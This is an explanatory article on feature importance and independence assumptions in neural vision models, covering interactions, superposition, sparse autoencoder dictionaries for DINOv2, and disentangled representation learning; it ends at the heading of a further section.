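# Feature importance and independence assumptions in neural perception models

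## Features, importance and four meanings of independence

A neural perception model is a neural network that takes in raw sensory data, usually an image, and predicts what the data show, such as the breed of a dog or whether a traffic light is red. Between input and output, the network computes many intermediate numbers. It learns the rules for computing them in training, so even the engineers who built a model often cannot say what a given prediction is based on. Feature importance methods try to explain predictions by scoring each part of the input, or each intermediate quantity, according to how much it matters. To score each feature separately, a method usually has to treat features as independent in some sense. But "independent" has four meanings in this literature, and a model can satisfy one and violate another. The examples are mostly images because most of the evidence comes from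 vision.

### From pixels to class scores

A convolutional network takes in a color image as a grid of pixels, with three numbers per pixel, and processes it in layers. Each unit, or neuron, computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a small region of the previous layer and then applies a simple function, usually the ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. The result is the unit's activation. The network reuses the same weights at every position, so one set of weights produces a map of activations, called a channel. Later layers combine the channels of earlier ones, and the last layer produces one score per class.

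*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) explains what some of these weights do in InceptionV1, an image classifier. One family of neurons responds to curves, each at a different angle. In the 5-by-5 grid of weights that connects a simpler curve detector to one of these neurons, the positive weights lie along the curve. Deeper in the network, a neuron detects cars, with weights that favor wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. The paper also reports small circuits that compute AND, OR and XOR (one or the other but not both) over visual features, none of which is a plain sum.

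The vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced, starts differently. It cuts the image into square patches, flattens each patch into a list of numbers, and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length (768 numbers in the base model). These vectors are the patch tokens. The model adds position information to each and puts one extra token, the class token, at the front. Two kinds of block then alternate. An attention block mixes information between tokens. An MLP block, which is a small two-layer network, updates each token separately. Neither block overwrites the token; each adds its output to what is already there. Leaving out a normalization step, one layer computes

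z′ = z + attention(z), and then z″ = z′ + MLP(z′).

The running total is called the residual stream. A final classifier computes the class scores from the class token's total. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that attention can connect any two patches from the first layer on, whereas a convolutional layer connects only neighboring positions.

*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) writes out that running total for CLIP, a model that maps images and text into a shared space. The final image vector equals the starting embedding plus one term for each of 384 attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention block) and one for each MLP block. But each block computes its term from the stream that earlier blocks have already modified, so deleting an early term also changes the later ones.

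The word "feature" has two meanings here. An input feature is a pixel or region of the image. An internal feature is a pattern in the network's activations, either a single neuron or a weighted combination of several, which Olah and colleagues call a direction. A headlight in a photograph is an input feature, and the activation that rises when a headlight appears is an internal one. The two are removed in different ways. Hiding the headlight requires choosing other pixels to replace it, and every later layer then recomputes its activations. Setting the internal activation to zero leaves the pixels unchanged, and other neurons may still carry the same information.

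### What "importance" can mean

*Null importance* (2026) proposes defining a feature's importance by first stating exactly what it would mean for the feature to be irrelevant. Different definitions of irrelevance give different notions of importance, and three of them matter most for perception models.

One meaning of importance is response, which is how much the model's output changes when we alter a feature and keep the rest of the image the same. We can measure it as f(x) − f(x′), where x is the original image and x′ is the altered one. This requires access to the model but no correct labels.

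Another is lost accuracy. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, a software package for computing importance scores, give the two standard versions. Permutation importance shuffles one feature across the dataset and keeps the model fixed:

importance = E[loss with the feature shuffled] − E[loss on the original data].

Leave-one-covariate-out importance trains a second model without the feature and compares its expected loss with the original model's. The result can differ widely from shuffling importance, because the second model can learn a substitute for the missing feature. Shuffling shows how one fixed model uses the feature, while retraining shows how well a training procedure can do without it. *Rule of Thumb* (2026), which proposes an explanation method of its own, observes that earlier methods for explaining single predictions all measured response, whereas scores based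 on predictive value described whole datasets.

The remaining notion is information about the target, which a feature carries if knowing it helps predict the label. This is a property of the data, so it can hold even for a feature that the model ignores.

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model's output and accuracy both depend on a feature that is unrelated to the target. The target is pure noise with variance 1. The feature x₁ also has variance 1 and is independent of the target, and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁. The model outputs x₁ − x₂, which is always zero, so its mean squared error is 1. Shuffling x₁ stops the two copies from canceling and raises the error to 3, so x₁ receives an importance of 2, the increase in error.

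*Feature salience* (2026) gives a similar example that can occur in photographs, where a watermark lies across the object and carries no information about its class. A good model may still use the watermark in order to subtract it from the object underneath. Some researchers call a feature important only if it is associated with the target, which excludes the watermark. Those who measure response or lost accuracy will include it. The two groups could agree on every measurement and still disagree about what "importance" means.

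Redundancy produces the opposite error. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, note that if two highly predictive features are perfectly correlated, removing them one at a time makes both look unimportant.

### Four meanings of independence

Statistical independence concerns the data. Features are independent in this sense if their joint distribution is the product of their separate ones:

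p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂) · … · p(xₙ).

If features are mutually independent, knowing one feature's value gives no information about another's. Features in photographs are far from independent, since neighboring pixels tend to share a color and headlights come in pairs. The assumption matters when a method has to fill in a missing region. The method can draw the replacement without regard to the parts of the image it keeps, or draw one that fits them. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that these two choices agree only when the features are mutually independent.

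Additive effects concern the function that the model computes. An additive model is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature:

f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₙ(xₙ).

Each g can be arbitrarily nonlinear, but the formula rules out interactions. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) defines an interaction as any non-additive effect of several features on an outcome. One of its examples is the word "not" in front of "good" in a film review. Image patches can interact in the same way.

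Separable internal directions are a matter of how the network stores what it has computed. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, describe a layer's activations as a sum h = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …, where wᵢ is the direction for feature i and aᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. The features are separable if

wᵢ · wⱼ ≈ 0 and aᵢaⱼ = 0 on most inputs, for every pair i ≠ j.

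Suppose each direction has length 1 and we read feature i by projecting h onto wᵢ. The result is aᵢ plus an error of aⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ) from every other feature j. With a dot product of 0.1, a fully active neighbor adds an error of 0.1, and an inactive one adds nothing. Small dot products and features that are seldom active together therefore both limit the error, which makes superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions, workable. Features that never appear together are strongly dependent in the statistical sense, because seeing one rules out the other. Two independent features that each appear in 10% of images would appear together in 1%.

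Conditional independence applies to models that predict several human-nameable concepts from one image. The model's joint prediction for concepts c₁ to cₖ is a product:

p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) · p(c₂ | x) · … · p(cₖ | x).

Many systems that attach logical rules to a neural network adopt this product form for convenience. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the practice. The product form can hold even when concepts depend heavily on each other in the world. The red and green lamps of a traffic light are almost never lit together, yet a clear photograph shows the state of both, and a prediction made with complete certainty always factorizes. If glare leaves red and green equally likely, with exactly one of them lit, the product form can give each lamp its correct 50%, but it must then put 25% on both lamps being lit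 and 25% on neither. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) names partly blocked views in self-driving cars as a setting where the true distribution does not factorize.

### A car with two headlights

Suppose a car detector draws part of its score from two headlights, A and B. Write v(A,B) for the score with both visible, v(A) and v(B) for the score with only one, and v(neither) for the score with both hidden. The interaction is what the separate effects fail to account for:

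interaction = v(A,B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither).

Three simple scoring rules give the following.

| Scoring rule | Score with both / one / neither | Drop from removing one | Drop from removing both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a point per headlight | 1 / 0.5 / 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| One point if either is visible | 1 / 1 / 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| One point only if both are visible | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 |

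Removing both headlights lowers the detector's score by one point under every rule. Removing only one lowers it by half a point, zero or one point, depending on the rule. Someone who tested each headlight separately would conclude under the "either" rule that neither matters, and under the "both" rule that the pair is worth two points, which is more than the detector's maximum score. The interaction is this discrepancy, the sum of the two single drops minus the joint drop. Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all orders of adding features, give each headlight half a point under all three rules. They add up to the correct total but don't distinguish the rules.

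Whether two features are additive can also depend on the rest of the image. A detector might need the headlights only when the radiator grille is out of view. *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (2024) therefore tests a pair against a set S of other visible features, comparing v(S,A) + v(S,B) with v(S,A,B) + v(S). If the sums differ for even one such set, the pair is not additive.

If every training photograph shows both headlights or neither, the three rules give identical scores on all of them, so accuracy on such photographs can't show which rule the network has learned. Only a picture with one headlight can distinguish the rules, and for this dataset an experimenter has to make one.

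### Correlated inputs, additive model, and the reverse

An additive model does not need independent inputs. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, give an example with exam results. A student earns 4 points for doing the homework and 4 for studying at least ten hours, and nothing else counts. Half the students do each, and 75% do both or neither. Each habit alone explains 9 units of the variance in points, but together they explain 12. Applied to explained variance, the interaction formula gives 12 − 9 − 9 + 0 = −6. Since the points are a pure sum, the −6 comes entirely from the dependence between the habits.

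Patches of the same photograph are strongly statistically dependent, but a vision model can still process them separately and add up their contributions. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (Murphy, 2026) removed the attention blocks from a small vision transformer, so that no information passed between patches. The class score is then a sum of one term per patch, because the network averages the patch vectors and applies a linear classifier. This additive network still classified 69.2% of validation images correctly on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 78.2% for the same architecture with attention.

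Conversely, statistical independence of the inputs does not make a model additive. Suppose a model multiplies two independent fair coin flips, with heads recorded as 1 and tails as 0. This is the "both headlights" rule again, since the second coin changes the output only if the first came up heads. If tails is recorded as −1 instead, the product behaves like XOR, which Ewald and colleagues use as a counterexample. Either coin alone then carries no information about the product, but the two together determine it.

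The two effects can also hide each other. König and colleagues compare the sum x₁ + x₂ of two independent, normally distributed inputs with x₁ + x₂ + √6·x₁x₂, where the inputs have a correlation of 0.5. In both cases each input alone explains half of the variance and the pair explains all of it, so the interaction formula applied to explained variance gives zero. To tell the cases apart, they fit the best additive model and measure the variance it leaves unexplained. This is zero for the plain sum and 26% for the other function, which is exactly the amount the correlation had masked.

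## How vision networks encode features

Researchers must identify which pattern of activations an internal feature is before they can score or remove it. The simplest account assigns each feature its own unit. Researchers later treated features as directions in activation space, and then allowed more directions than the space has dimensions. These later accounts can describe features that no single unit matches, but they depend more on how often features occur together.

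### One unit per feature

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested the one-unit account on convolutional networks. They assembled images with labels for colors, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, most of them drawn pixel by pixel, and compared every unit with 1,197 such concepts. For each unit they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset. They enlarged the unit's activation map to the size of the image, marked the region above that level, and compared it with the region that carries the label:

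IoU = area in both regions / area in either region.

Bau and colleagues calculate intersection over union (IoU) by adding up the intersection and union areas separately over all the relevant images, then dividing the first total by the second. They count a unit as a detector for a concept if its IoU is above 0.04. The marked region is tiny, so the IoU can be low even when the whole region lies on the concept. If the concept covers ten times as much area, for example, the IoU is only 0.1.

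Human raters partly confirmed the automatic labels. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier that Bau and colleagues trained on scenes, raters agreed on an interpretation for 194 of 256 units. They judged the automatic label descriptive for 71% of those units, compared with 91% for human-written labels. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because the dataset had few labels for simple patterns.

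Bau and colleagues then tested whether individual units match meaningful concepts better than random mixtures of units do. If such concepts lay in most directions of activation space, individual units would do no better. The researchers applied a random rotation to the 256 activations, making each new "unit" a mixture of the original ones. The next layer can undo the rotation exactly, so the network's predictions stay the same, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Two representations can therefore support identical predictions even if one is much easier to interpret unit by unit.

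According to Elhage and colleagues, a ReLU can push features to line up with the unit axes because it acts on each unit separately, which makes those axes different from all other directions. The residual stream of a transformer has no such preferred axes, so results about units in convolutional networks don't carry over to the 768 coordinates of a vision transformer's tokens.

Even in convolutional networks, most units and most concepts have no match. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that in ResNet, the architecture with the most detectors, only a small fraction of units pass the 4% threshold for matching a concept, and about three quarters of the concepts match no unit. A match does not show that the network uses the unit, so researchers test this by switching the unit off.

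### Units that respond to several unrelated things

Many units respond to more than one thing, and researchers call these units polysemantic. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. An importance score for this unit would combine the contributions of cats and cars, so the score couldn't show which of them mattered.

A unit may respond to several features because the network has too few units. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) lists other possible causes: features that are rotated relative to the unit axes, side effects of training, and noise that leads a network to store the same feature redundantly. For example, if a layer with two units represents two features along the two diagonals, both units respond to both features, even though there is enough room for each feature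 to have its own unit. A weighted sum of the units still recovers either feature perfectly.

Researchers turned from units to weighted sums of directions. Elhage and colleagues add a requirement they call decomposability, which means that the meaning of a feature must not depend on the values of the others. Without it, a researcher couldn't study features one at a time even after finding all the directions.

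### Two features in one dimension

A layer with d dimensions can have at most d perpendicular directions, so in superposition some directions must overlap. Elhage and colleagues studied this in small networks that compress a list of feature values x into a shorter list, h = Wx. The networks then rebuild the original list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a learned offset.

In the smallest case, two features share a single number. One solution is W = [1, −1], which gives h = x₁ − x₂. With b = 0, the network rebuilds x₁ as ReLU(h) and x₂ as ReLU(−h). If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 0.8, h is 0.8 and the network correctly returns 0.8 and 0. If only feature 2 is active, with the same value, h is −0.8 and the network correctly returns 0 and 0.8. If both are active at 0.8, h is 0 and the network incorrectly returns 0 for both.

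To see what this costs, suppose that each feature is active 5% of the time, with a value drawn evenly between 0 and 1. All the error comes from inputs where both are active. On those, the network subtracts the smaller value from the larger one and returns zero for the smaller one, so it is off by the smaller value twice. The squared error is 2·min(x₁, x₂)², which averages 1/3. If q is the probability that both are active, then

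expected error = q/3.

The single dimension can also store only feature 1, or store the average of the two features and return it for both. The errors, again without an offset, depend on how the features co-occur.

| How the features co-occur | Chance that both are active | Opposite directions | Ignore one feature | Store the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0 | 0 | 0.0167 | 0.0167 |
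| Independently | 0.0025 | 0.0008 | 0.0167 | 0.0160 |
| Always together | 0.05 | 0.0167 | 0.0167 | 0.0042 |

Sharing a dimension causes little error when the features are rarely active together. Rarity alone isn't enough, since each feature is equally rare in all three rows. If the features are independent, rarity guarantees that they seldom co-occur, because q is then the square of 5%. If they always occur together, sharing a dimension this way is no better than ignoring one of them, and storing their average is four times better than either.

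In the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, features that never co-occurred ended up in opposite directions. Features that always co-occurred got perpendicular directions if there was room and neighboring directions otherwise. When such features were also active often, they merged into one. In a larger network with ten dimensions and two groups of ten co-occurring features, the directions within each group were nearly perpendicular, and the overlaps were between the groups. A vision network that worked this way could keep fur, ears and eyes distinct and reuse the same dimensions for windows and doors. Olah and colleagues had already suggested something similar for InceptionV1, where one layer spreads its car feature over units that mainly detect dogs. Later layers can still separate the two as long as dogs and cars don't appear together.

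*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) separates two kinds of interference. Alternating interference arises when one feature is active and the network has to detect that the other is not. Simultaneous interference arises when both are active. In the two-feature example, the ReLU removes all alternating interference. It does not remove all of it when a network packs five features into two dimensions as a pentagon, because neighboring directions have a dot product of about 0.31. The network then needs a negative offset to cancel the resulting error.

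Overlap can also be useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network to compress lists of the words that occur in passages of Wikipedia. Words that tend to appear together received overlapping directions, so "December" helped the network rebuild "Christmas". This arrangement was most common when the network had few dimensions or when training penalized large weights. The overlap stops helping on data where the words co-occur differently. The experiment used text, but parts of objects in photographs are also strongly correlated, so there is little reason to expect the features in vision networks to be rare and unrelated.

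*Spectral Superposition* (2026) raises a similar objection to representing features as a list of directions. If a network stores three related features in a shared plane, their arrangement there carries information, and a method that returns three separate vectors discards that information.

### The linear representation hypothesis and sparse autoencoders

The idea that networks store features in this way has a name, the linear representation hypothesis. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, state it as follows. An activation vector a with d numbers is a weighted sum of directions from a dictionary of c directions, each of length 1:

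a = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + z_cD_c,

under three conditions.

1. Overcompleteness: there are many more directions than dimensions, c ≫ d.
2. Near-orthogonality: |Dᵢ · Dⱼ| ≤ ε for every pair of different directions, where ε is small.
3. Sparsity: at most k of the weights z are nonzero for any one vector, with k ≪ c.

The conditions do not guarantee that a person could understand the directions. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the conditions are at most necessary for an interpretable dictionary, not sufficient.

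If the hypothesis holds, finding a network's features becomes a search for the dictionary. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, performs the search. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of weights, z = ReLU(Ex + b). Its decoder rebuilds the vector as x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, and the d's are the dictionary. Bereska and colleagues give the standard training objective:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …).

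The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second, whose strength is λ, rewards using few directions.

The second term also shrinks weights that should be large. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) measured this effect in a small artificial network by keeping the set of active directions fixed and refitting their weights for accuracy alone. The weights rose by 22.5% on average. Rankings of features by activation strength inherit this bias. A common alternative, the TopK autoencoder, drops the penalty and keeps the k largest weights. Refitting changed its weights by only 0.05% on average.

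### A dictionary for DINOv2

The most detailed study of such a dictionary in a vision model is by Fel and colleagues. They examined DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabeled images and reused in many other systems. The version they chose represents an image as 261 tokens of 768 numbers each. These are 256 image patch tokens, a class token and four "register" tokens that belong to no patch.

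They collected the tokens of 1.4 million ImageNet images in a matrix A and looked for weights Z and a dictionary D that solve

minimize ‖A − ZD‖², with Z ≥ 0, at most 8 nonzero weights per token, and every Dᵢ in conv(A).

The convex hull, conv(A), is the set of all weighted averages of real activations. Ordinary SAEs tend to find different directions each time they are trained, and restricting the directions to this set makes the results more stable. The dictionary has 32,000 directions, about 42 per dimension. Using 8 directions per token, it accounts for more than 88% of the variance in the activations. The analysis does not capture whatever DINOv2 stores in the remainder.

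Fel and colleagues then asked which directions matter for three tasks: classifying the image, outlining objects and estimating depth. For each task they used a linear head, which computes its outputs from the activations as Y = AWᵀ. Replacing A with ZD gives

Y ≈ ZDWᵀ = ZW′, where W′ = DWᵀ.

Each entry of W′ is the change in one output when a direction's activation increases by one. The importance of a direction is its average activation times that effect, or E(Z)W′ for the whole dictionary. A direction with an average activation of 0.2 and an effect of 3 contributes 0.6 to the output on average. A linear head adds the effects of the activations, with no interactions between them, so this score is the best one under the usual tests, which check how well scores predict the change in output when a feature is removed. The guarantee covers only the step from the last layer to the output, not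 the layers that compute the activations from the pixels.

Classification, outlining objects and estimating depth drew on largely different directions. Classification used a broad set. The 50 most important directions for outlining objects were all active along contours. For depth, Fel and colleagues removed particular cues from images and found three main families of directions, which respond to perspective lines, shadows and changes in texture.

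For several classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important directions for classification is active on tokens all over the image except on the animal. When Fel and colleagues masked the animal, the activation in the background disappeared too, which would not happen if the direction simply detected background. They call these directions "Elsewhere" concepts and interpret them as "the object exists, but this token is not the object". This is possible because attention lets a background token take in information from the animal's tokens. A heatmap of where the direction is active would highlight the background, and a viewer would wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on it, because the heatmap doesn't show which pixels cause the activation.

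### Departures from near-orthogonality

The dictionary satisfies the first condition of the hypothesis by design. It also satisfies the third, sparsity, except for three directions that are active throughout the dataset and encode whether a token lies on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image.

The directions in the dictionary are less orthogonal than the near-orthogonality assumption implies. Fel and colleagues compared their inner products with those of random vectors and of an arrangement that keeps overlaps as small as possible. Most pairs in the dictionary overlap little, but it has many more strongly overlapping pairs than either comparison. The dictionary started out random, so training moved it away from orthogonality. Some pairs are antipodal, meaning that they point in almost exactly opposite directions, such as those for white and black shirts or vertical and horizontal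 lines. The 100 most important directions for each task resemble each other more than random sets of directions do, and lie mostly within a few dimensions.

Antipodal pairs violate the second condition as written, but the two-feature example predicts them for features that exclude each other. The clusters are harder to explain. How often two directions are active together correlates only weakly with how similar they are (r = 0.28), so co-occurrence explains little of the geometry. Fel and colleagues add that a reconstruction method may produce a positive correlation of this kind by itself.

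Some of the clustering may come from the method. Training with squared error favors placing more of the SAE's directions where the activations vary most, as Fel and colleagues acknowledge. The convex hull restriction could add to the clustering, because averages of real activations keep any offset that all the activations share. Neither explanation accounts for the antipodal pairs.

Clusters also complicate the importance scores. If two directions are nearly parallel, activation can shift from one to the other with almost no change in the reconstruction. The pair's total importance is still meaningful, but how it is split between the two directions depends on the encoder.

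Chiaburu and colleagues found more evidence against the hypothesis in 27 other dictionaries, trained on tokens from DINOv2 and two other vision models. The hypothesis requires dictionaries to be both sparse and nearly orthogonal. Their sparsest dictionaries, with fewer than 1% of the directions active, contained pairs of directions with overlaps of 0.84 to 0.99. The dictionaries with the smallest maximum overlap, 0.21 to 0.31, had about half of their directions active at once. For each model, that maximum was identical across three image collections, which suggests that training had hardly moved the closest pairs from their random starting points.

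All 27 dictionaries explained 89% to 99% of the variance, but this is weak evidence that a person could understand them. To measure how understandable they were, Chiaburu and colleagues gave a language model captions of image patches along with one direction's activations, and had it describe what the direction responds to. The language model then used its description to predict the activations on other images. The average correlation between predicted and real activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, depending on the dictionary. The captions leave out much of what a patch shows, which may partly explain the low correlations. In a small check with human volunteers, covering two directions and 14 images, the model's scores and the volunteers' scores had a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

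### The Minkowski hypothesis

Fel and colleagues propose a different geometry, in which a token is a sum of mixtures. A token on a rabbit might combine a mixture of animals that is mostly rabbit, a mixture of colors that is mostly brown and a mixture of textures that is mostly fluffy. Each group, such as animals or colors, has a set of reference points called archetypes, and a mixture is a weighted average of them with positive weights that add up to 1. The possible mixtures of one group fill a region with the archetypes at its corners. The possible tokens fill the Minkowski sum of these regions, which is the set of all points formed by adding one point from each region.

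The proposal follows from how attention works. An attention head gives each token a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens, with positive weights that add up to 1, so its output is a mixture in this sense. The attention block adds the outputs of its heads, and the result lies in a Minkowski sum. The proof covers only what an attention block adds to the residual stream. The MLP blocks also add to this stream, and their output need not be a mixture.

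Fel and colleagues offer three observations as preliminary support. A straight line from one token to another quickly left the region where real tokens lie, whereas a path along neighboring tokens stayed close to it. Weighted averages of about 10 archetypes per image reconstructed tokens as accurately as the SAE did. The archetypes also fell into groups whose members tend to be active together.

The first observation is weak evidence, since a path through real tokens almost inevitably stays near them. It shows that the region is curved or has gaps, which is true of many geometries. The second observation comes from comparing archetypes chosen separately for each image with a single dictionary for all images, which favors the archetypes. Fel and colleagues say the results are compatible with the hypothesis but that other mechanisms could produce them.

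If the hypothesis is right, a feature such as "rabbit" can be turned up only until it makes up 100% of the mixture, whereas a feature that is a direction could be turned up without limit. Pushing the activations past 100% would make them unlike any that the network computes from real images.

If a layer's activations form a Minkowski sum of regions, one for each group of features, nobody can recover the groups from those activations alone, because different sets of regions can have the same sum. A regular hexagon, for example, is the Minkowski sum of three line segments and also of two triangles pointing in opposite directions. Fel and colleagues suggest using the attention weights and earlier layers to determine which groups the network combines.

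### Recovered features that have no effect

A dictionary direction can match a real feature and still be useless for detecting it. Bal showed this in an artificial network whose true features he knew. The network compressed 32 features into 8 dimensions and represented 22 of them well. He trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on it and counted a feature as recovered if some dictionary direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with the feature's true direction. By this standard, a well-trained SAE recovered all 22.

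For 2 of the 22, the matching direction was never active when the feature was present, although the similarity was above 0.999. Setting such a weight to zero changes nothing, so an ablation test would declare the feature irrelevant. In a deliberately degraded SAE the same happened for 3 of 18 recovered features. (Bal's abstract gives a much higher figure, 77%, but it counts every matched pair in an earlier run, and only one of the inactive pairs in that run met the 0.90 standard.)

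The cause was antipodal pairs, in which the network had stored two features in opposite directions. The SAE learned one direction for their shared axis, and because its encoder passes only positive values, that direction responds to only one feature of the pair. The similarity score ignores sign, so it counts both features as learned. Yet when Bal forced the direction on with a negative sign, the missing feature's output rose strongly and specifically, so the direction could control a feature it could not detect. This problem does not affect the antipodal pairs that Fel and colleagues found in DINOv2, because their dictionary has a separate direction for each member.

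Bal's check on a real model was small and used the language model GPT-2. In a published SAE for GPT-2, 7 of 83 concepts had a reasonably similar direction, by a looser standard, and one of those 7 directions was never active when its concept was present. Hoang (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, also studied language models. He removed the same feature in many contexts and recorded how the output changed each time. Few features changed the output in one consistent direction. So even a feature that has a clear description and affects the output may not have a single effect for an importance score to summarize.

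### Why reading and writing take different directions

Bal's silent features show that the phrase "the direction of a feature" is ambiguous. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) argue in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* that every concept needs two directions. Activations move along the encoding direction when the concept becomes more present. Projecting the activations onto the decoding direction measures how present the concept is.

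They start from a simple model of a patch's activations, x = αs + βd. Here α is how present the concept is, s is its encoding direction, and βd is unrelated variation. To read α, one needs a decoding direction w that responds to s and ignores d:

w · s = 1 and w · d = 0.

If s = (1, 0) and d = (1, 1), the activations are (α + β, β), and the right choice is w = (1, −1), since α + β − β = α. The decoding direction is 45 degrees away from the encoding direction. It gives a large weight to the second coordinate, which carries no information about the concept but makes it possible to subtract the noise, just as the watermark helped the classifier.

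Projecting patches onto w shows where in an image the concept is present, while moving activations along s and watching the output shows whether the prediction depends on the concept. Doumanoglou and colleagues combine both methods in a contribution map for networks that average over positions before a final linear layer. Each patch's contribution is the effect of s on the class score times the amount of the concept in the patch, as measured with w relative to a neutral reference.

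Estimating s brings back statistical independence. If we know α for many patches, a standard formula gives

s = cov(x, α) / var(α).

Substituting the model for x gives s + d · cov(β, α)/var(α). The second term is zero only if the unrelated variation is uncorrelated with the concept. When the model includes several concepts, correlations between them add similar terms. For example, a patch that shows a car usually doesn't show a tree, so the estimate for "car" includes a negative contribution from "tree".

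Doumanoglou and colleagues avoid this by using only patches where the concept is present and assuming that its strength there is independent of the other concepts. In artificial data with three concepts, the correction recovered the true encoding directions almost perfectly, while the uncorrected formula was less reliable. But they drew the strengths independently within each group of patches, so the data satisfied the assumption by design. The assumption may fail for real car patches, because a large, close car fills its patch and leaves less room for the road, which makes the strengths of the two concepts dependent.

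### Training for statistical independence

All of these methods analyze a network that has already been trained. An older approach is to find or train representations whose components are statistically independent, in the hope that these components will be meaningful.

The classic method, independent component analysis, assumes that the data are a linear mixture of independent sources, x = As, and searches for the unmixing that makes the outputs as independent as possible. *Independent Component Analysis, a New Concept?* (Comon, 1994) showed that this recovers the sources, up to their order and scale, if at most one of them is normally distributed. For example, two sources that are each uniform between −1 and 1 fill a square. If the square is rotated by 45 degrees, an extreme value of one coordinate forces the other to be near zero. This dependence makes the original axes detectable. Two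 normally distributed sources with equal variance form a round cloud, and its coordinates are independent under every rotation. Bell and Sejnowski (1997) applied the method to patches of natural photographs in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes Are Edge Filters* and obtained detectors for edges at particular places and angles.

Whole images are not linear mixtures, since objects hide one another and lighting multiplies color. Disentangled autoencoders therefore use neural networks for both the encoding and the decoding. In *beta-VAE* (2017), Higgins, Matthey and colleagues trained an encoder to turn an image into a few numbers, called latents, with the objective

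loss = reconstruction error + β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The second term measures how far the encoder's distribution q over the latents is from a reference p in which all latents are independent and normally distributed. Raising β pushes the latents harder toward independence. This was meant to make each latent follow one factor of the scene, such as an object's size or position. Bau and colleagues similarly define a disentangled representation as one whose variables align with a meaningful factorization of the problem.

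Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that independence alone can't ensure that a model's latents are disentangled. If a model has found the true factors and they are independent, one can stretch or compress the scale of each factor until it has a standard normal distribution, rotate the result so that every new coordinate mixes all the factors, and then reverse the stretching. The new latents are independent and have the same distribution as the true factors, and a decoder that first undoes these steps produces the same images. The two models therefore can't be distinguished with any amount of unlabeled data, although only the first is disentangled. The rotation in *Network Dissection* also changed what each unit meant without changing any prediction.

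Despite the theorem, particular methods could still succeed on particular images thanks to helpful biases in their architecture. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and the strength of the penalty mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels.

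Later work adds the missing assumptions. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2020) recovers the factors when an additional observed variable, such as a class label or the time of recording, changes their distributions enough. The factors then need to be independent only given that variable. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) uses pairs of images that share some of their factors. *When Is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?* (Horan, Richardson and Weiss, 2021) needs no extra data, but it assumes that the factors are not normally distributed and that small steps of equal size in the factors always change the image by the same amount.

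A method that rewards independent latents can also meet its objective without finding the true factors when those factors are correlated, as they usually are in photographs. Suppose that the widths and heights of objects generate the data and are jointly normal with equal variance and a positive correlation. Their sum and difference are then independent, so the method will favor overall size and elongation over width and height.

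In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) studied 4,260 models trained on artificial images in which chosen factors were correlated. The models' latents mixed those factors. A small number of labels was enough to correct a model after training, and training on pairs of related images prevented the mixing.

*Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) weakens the independence requirement. It requires only that every combination of factor values be possible, even if some are much rarer than others. For example, wide objects may usually be tall, as long as some are short. This improved the recovery of correlated factors on several benchmarks, in some cases by more than 60% over earlier methods. The weaker condition still fails if a combination never occurs, as with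 the photographs that show both headlights or neither.

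## How much of image classification is adding up local evidence

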